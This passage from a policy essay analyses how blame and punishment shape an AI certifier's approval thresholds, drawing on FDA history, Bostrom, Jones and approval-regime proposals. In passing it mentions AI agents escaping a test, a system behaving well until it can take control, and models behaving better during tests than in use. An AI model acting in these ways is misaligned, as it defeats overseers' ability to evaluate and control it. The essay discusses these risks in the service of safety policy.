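| 1% of the delay, and no more for extinction than for 10,000 deaths | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 2 |

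A certifier who is punished for the full harm of a catastrophe but for little of the harm from delay sets a threshold a hundred times too strict, as the FDA's critics would expect. If the punishment stops growing at 10,000 deaths, and the blame for ordinary accidents stays the same, the threshold becomes 4,000 times too lax.

The two distortions cancel out if punishment stops growing at 80 million deaths, 1% of 8 billion. Catastrophic stakes therefore reverse the bias if the certifier fears causing extinction less than being fully blamed for 80 million deaths.

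These inputs are illustrative, and changing some of them would move the threshold a lot. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. The estimate of 1 million lives lost to a year's delay assumes that getting the model a year earlier would prevent fewer than 2% of those deaths. If it would prevent all of them, the right threshold would be about 1 in 130. The calculation also assumes that waiting a year would avert the catastrophe. If a year of safety work removed only a tenth of the risk, the right threshold would rise to about 1 in 800. Counting future generations would lower the threshold enormously.

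The 1% weight on delay combines the chance that anyone notices the lost lives with how angry they would be. This weight would be too low for a drug like RP1, whose delay made national news. The limit of 10,000 deaths is roughly the number of children thalidomide injured. Real punishments may stop growing well before that limit, since Vioxx may have caused more than 88,000 heart attacks and strokes and no senior FDA official appears to have lost a job over it.

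### Punishments that cannot grow with the harm

Companies face a similar limit. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) modelled people and firms that could cause more damage than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

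Such a company will also spend too little on safety. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $50 million to the public but only $1 million to the company. Insurance doesn't solve the problem by itself, because much of the premium would pay for losses the company would never have to bear.

An official can lose a job, a reputation or their liberty only once, and if everyone dies, nobody is left to punish them. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, favours using lawsuits to control AI companies, but he concedes that they do little good when "no one is alive to sue or be sued". *Economics of Catastrophes* makes the same point about nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which neither insurance nor liability could have prevented. A certifier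 who cared only about punishment, and expected none after extinction, would have a threshold of 100%.

In *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke, uses the title phrase to mean the neglect of rare catastrophes. He gives weak deterrence as one cause and "mass numbing", in which people's concern fails to keep pace with the number of victims, as another. Mass numbing would limit the blame even for a disaster that left many survivors to assign it.

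Shavell's analysis suggests a partial remedy. When the law punishes only carelessness, a company can escape liability by taking proper care, so even one with limited assets has a stronger reason to take it. A certifier could likewise face punishment for skipping a required test, whether or not anything went wrong, so the punishment could come before a catastrophe. The repeat measurements in Gujarat worked this way, but the inspectors there knew exactly what to measure.

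### Disasters that nobody can learn from

Regulators have usually gained their powers after a disaster. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, recounts that Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. Lawmakers could not respond this way to a disaster that caused human extinction.

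People often do learn to manage slower dangers. Wiener (2005), reviewing Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* and Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, points out that a resource usually becomes scarcer and more expensive before it runs out, which gives societies time to respond. A sudden extinction might give no such warning. In his 2016 article, Wiener argues that this inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is.

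A certifier who acts on such a risk will nearly always look wrong. Imagine separate decisions about 1,000 models, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction. If the threshold for refusal is 1 in 8,000, the certifier should refuse them all, though on average 999 would have been safe. If each wrongful delay leads to 1 million deaths, those 999 refusals would lead to 999 million deaths, while the one correct refusal would save 8 billion lives. The policy is worthwhile on average, but critics could point to hundreds of mistakes, and its defenders might not be able to tell which refusal prevented extinction.

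The Cold War ended without settling how likely nuclear war had been. According to *Economics of Catastrophes*, many opinion leaders put the chance of a nuclear war that would kill tens of millions at around 1% a year. No such war happened, but even if that estimate was right, the chance of avoiding one for 40 years was about 67%. People who thought the danger was exaggerated and people who thought the world had been lucky could therefore both claim that events supported them.

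Pressure for speed makes it harder to keep refusing. If an official makes an American developer wait, the developer can complain about lost sales, and politicians can complain that China is catching up. They can do so even if nobody notices the patients who died without a cure. If such complaints made the certifier take full account of the harm from delay, and punishment for catastrophe still stopped growing at 10,000 deaths, the approval threshold would rise from a 50% risk of catastrophe to 99%.

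### Forces that could keep a certifier cautious

Officials and their children would also die in an extinction, but self-preservation does not become stronger when billions of other people share the danger. About 40,000 Americans, or roughly 1 in 8,500, die on the roads each year. Someone who cared only about their own survival might therefore worry no more about a 1-in-8,000 chance of extinction than about a year of ordinary driving.

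Selfish people might take the larger gamble willingly. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could greatly extend life, an official with 20 years left to live could gain much more time than they risked. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should.

Conscience could do more, because an official can care about 8 billion deaths without expecting punishment. It may have led Amodei to postpone Anthropic's training run and the AI employees to call for a slowdown. Mass numbing may weaken conscience too, but it needn't eliminate it. In the example, an official would already be about cautious enough if they cared as much about extinction as about receiving full blame for 80 million deaths.

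Public dread may also keep regulators cautious. Wiener's review cites research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others showing that people sometimes neglect routine risks and exaggerate rare, frightening ones. Nuclear power fits this finding, since Three Mile Island caused no known deaths but affected licensing for decades. In a later article, Wiener predicts that experts will usually worry more than the public about catastrophes nobody has experienced. AI seems to be at least a partial exception, since most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll opposed building superhuman AI before it is proven safe. But people who dread AI in general might still not notice which training run their government allowed.

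Smaller accidents could make a certifier more cautious before a large one happens. Suppose that the same flaw could cause either extinction or an accident that kills 10,000 people. A certifier whose fear stops growing at 10,000 deaths fears the two equally, and refuses approval when their combined chance exceeds 1 in 2. That certifier would refuse at a 1-in-8,000 chance of extinction only if the smaller accident were about 4,000 times as likely as extinction. For certifiers who refuse at a lower combined chance, the smaller accident wouldn't have to be as likely, but Weil acknowledges that liability won't deter a danger that is unlikely to produce near misses. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control would be such a danger.

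Even when a smaller accident happens, people may not blame a certifier. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, for example, there was nobody in government to punish, because no official had approved the test.

### Strict about small harms and lax about large ones

One certifier could make both mistakes. In the next example, a year's delay costs 1,000 lives, and the certifier again feels 1% of that loss and fears nothing more than the blame for 10,000 deaths:

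| Deaths if the product proves harmful | Right threshold | Certifier's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 in 11 | 1 in 11 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 11 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 billion | about 1 in 8 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

The certifier is too strict about anything that would kill fewer than a million people and too lax about anything that would kill more. The threshold is a million deaths because 1% of the harm then equals the maximum punishment. It stays the same however harmful delay is.

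Harsher punishment alone would not fix this. Doubling the punishment for every wrongful approval would lower the certifier's threshold for extinction to about 1 in 2,000, which is still 4,000 times too high. It would also make the certifier even more overcautious about small harms. A reformer would need penalties that distinguish between dangers, such as punishment for failing to investigate a possible catastrophe.

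American policy in 2026 partly fits this pattern. The government had Fable taken offline within days over a weakness that Anthropic considered narrow, but the executive order on voluntary reviews doesn't ask developers to wait before training a more powerful model. Fear of blame is not the only explanation. Officials could already apply export controls to a finished model but had no equivalent power over training, and some of them may think extinction extremely unlikely.

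The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set strict limits on tiny doses of radiation, yet it let the Davis-Besse plant keep running while its own staff suspected cracks in the reactor lid. This may also reflect the same bias, though a wish to spare the owner expense is enough to explain the Davis-Besse decision.

### Whether safety is worth the wait

The right threshold depends on whose lives count. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, included all the people who could live if humanity spread to other stars. If each of the 10 trillion or so stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. Despite this loss, Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the future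 that extinction would eliminate. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion.

The argument changes if only existing people count, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom's 2026 paper adopts this view and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, the threshold formula applies with these losses per person:

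- wrongful refusal costs 1,360 years, the difference between 1,400 and 40
- wrongful approval costs the 40 years that people would have had anyway

Launching is then the better choice if the chance of extinction is below 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, this threshold would fall to 33%.

The 97% threshold is so much higher than 1 in 8,000 because it rests on the assumption that refusal is permanent. When waiting is possible, Bostrom finds that it is often worthwhile. The delay tends to be short when safety research progresses very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little. In his basic model, the best wait is less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

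Bostrom's model uses a simplified death rate that favours speed. In the model, everybody has a 1-in-40 chance of dying in each year before superintelligence arrives, whereas 170,000 deaths a day among 8 billion people is about 1 in 130 a year. If the risk of catastrophe started at 20% and halved every year, this simplification would shorten the best wait only slightly, from about four years to about three.

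The timing of Bostrom's pause is a more serious problem. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a fully capable system directly. He therefore often favours developing the system quickly and then pausing before widespread use, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For a certifier, that would mean approving training readily and release slowly. But during the pause, thieves could steal the system, or it could escape from its developer. If the danger begins during training, a certifier who waits until release to be cautious will act too late.

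In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view or the one he would endorse overall. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Even people alive today have conflicting interests, because the old and seriously ill have the most to gain from faster AI development, while a healthy child has time to wait.

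### Growth, income and the price of risk

The case for accepting a large risk is weaker for people who expect AI to make them richer rather than keep them alive. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighed faster growth against the chance of extinction. In one of his examples, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of ending humanity. Over 40 years, incomes rise about 50-fold and the chance of extinction reaches about one in three. Jones's models suggest that people might accept that gamble, according to The Digital Speaker's summary, *AI: The Double-Edged Sword of Progress*.

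The answer depends heavily on how much extra income improves wellbeing. Suppose that a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of wellbeing. If every 1% rise in income adds the same amount of wellbeing, a 50-fold rise could add 3.9 units, and people should accept up to a 39% risk of extinction. If no income can raise wellbeing above 7 units, they should accept at most about 14%. Bostrom, summarizing Jones's work, notes that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because the gamble then offers extra years of life as well as money.

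Safety research could also make waiting more valuable. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to let society pause AI and improve its safety. An August 2025 update reported an error in the code behind the table of best pauses. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some cases. Because one coding error can change conclusions about the best length of a pause, they should be treated as provisional.

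A government can also pay to reduce the danger instead of only approving or delaying models. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a follow-up paper on how much to spend on this. In his 2005 review, Wiener suggested about $1.5 million as a possible world average for the value of a life in cost-benefit analysis. At that rate, removing a 1-in-8,000 chance of killing 8 billion people is worth $1.5 trillion. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. A democratic government could therefore justify the spending without accepting Bostrom's earlier argument, which could require extreme sacrifices from people alive today for future generations.

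### When waiting gives the lead to someone else

Waiting reduces the risk only if nobody more reckless goes ahead. Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe, and a year of safety work would lower this to 4%. A rival's model has a 10% chance. If the delay gave the rival a 30% chance of building the decisive system first, the overall risk would rise to 5.8%. The delay would do more harm than good if the rival's chance of building it first were above about 17%.

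This is a reason to seek an agreement that binds both developers, because then neither can gain the lead by rushing. But Bostrom warns that parties to an international pause might cheat or accuse one another of cheating. He also lists several ways a pause could make later caution harder:

- It comes too early, and people conclude that pausing is pointless.
- Computers and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so AI advances dangerously fast when it ends.
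- Governments exempt military work, and development moves somewhere with less public scrutiny.
- Campaigners demand a pause, nobody complies, no catastrophe follows, and the public stops believing their warnings.

These are possibilities rather than estimates. Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign for a pause might also do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

### An approval regime for AI

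*Certified Safe* proposes a regulator modelled mainly on the FAA. It would cover any model whose developer planned to use more than a set amount of computing power, and would work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, its expected abilities, and its safety and security measures, and needs the regulator's permission to begin.
2. During training, the regulator monitors progress and sets requirements for release. The developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
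3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions of its use and the safeguards that must continue after release.

The main attraction of approval regulation is that the regulator can act before a dangerous model exists. Training frontier models is expensive, so only a few companies would need approval, and they already follow similar steps to build a model. The regulator would also see information that companies now keep to themselves. According to *Certified Safe*, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were among those who had publicly supported it. The White House had rejected the idea by July 2026.

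Daniel Carpenter, whose model of the FDA explains the value of waiting for evidence, is more sceptical about copying the agency. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that drug approval relies on conditions that AI may not meet:

| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product | The same molecule in every pill | A model that developers and customers can modify after testing |
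| Known dangers | Familiar injuries, such as liver damage, that large trials can measure | Harms that may never have happened or occurred to anyone |
| Visible testing | Registered trials that involve hospitals and outside experts | Tests that a developer can run in private |
| Enforcement | Doctors, insurers and police who help keep unapproved drugs off the market | Training runs that a small or foreign developer might hide |

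The lack of known dangers is probably the hardest of these problems to solve. AI companies look for hazards through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during tests than in use. A certifier could collect a lot of evidence about familiar hazards without learning much about the most important one.

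Enforcement may be easier because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice an unreported attempt. Better algorithms could make such attempts harder to notice over time by reducing the computing power a dangerous model needs. *Certified Safe* also lists the computing threshold and the use of unapproved models inside companies among the main difficulties.

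Even the FDA struggles to enforce its conditions after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. An AI regulator that approved models on condition that developers kept testing them would need some way to enforce that condition.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out requiring approval for AI. American drug regulation took decades to develop, as scientists invented better trials and Congress responded to disasters. Regulators could learn what to measure in AI through lighter rules, such as compulsory reports of accidents and test results, before they get a veto. But Carpenter and Ezell also recognise that learning gradually is dangerous, because the worst accidents might be impossible to recover from.

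They also warn against choosing the strictest possible rule just because somebody can imagine the end of the world. Wiener similarly argues in his review that people can imagine endless catastrophes if they consider very small probabilities, and that preventing one catastrophe can cause another. A certifier who refused every model with any conceivable path to extinction would also refuse models that could help stop a pandemic.

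### The appeal of a regulator that delays too much

Someone who wants AI development to slow down may see the faults Friedman found in the FDA as advantages. They may support an approval regime because they expect frightened officials to delay everything, even if the officials can't tell which models are dangerous. This reasoning has some force. If a year's delay causes 1 million deaths and the chance of catastrophe is 1%, refusing approval is right even when the official does it for the wrong reasons. Nuclear licensing also suggests that a strict regulator can help to discourage a whole industry, although much of the discouragement came from weak demand and high construction costs.

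An over-cautious regulator might delay the wrong things. If officials fear scandals more than extinction, they could hold back a medical chatbot for giving some bad advice while approving the training of a much more powerful model that nobody outside the company will use. Bostrom worries about rules that slow useful applications without reducing the real danger. A company facing long release delays might also keep its best models for internal research, where they could help build their successors.

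Such a regime would also be politically fragile. Congress and the White House forced the FDA and the NRC to speed up once enough people objected to delay, and AI companies have more money than most drugmakers. If supporters had promised that the regulator would find dangerous models and it found none, it would look unnecessary.

People who want a slowdown could ask for one directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, propose a global ban on developing advanced AI, and Amodei wants a mandatory wait before companies use a new frontier model to improve the next one. A fixed wait would delay both safe and dangerous models, but its length would not depend on which disasters an official feared being blamed for.
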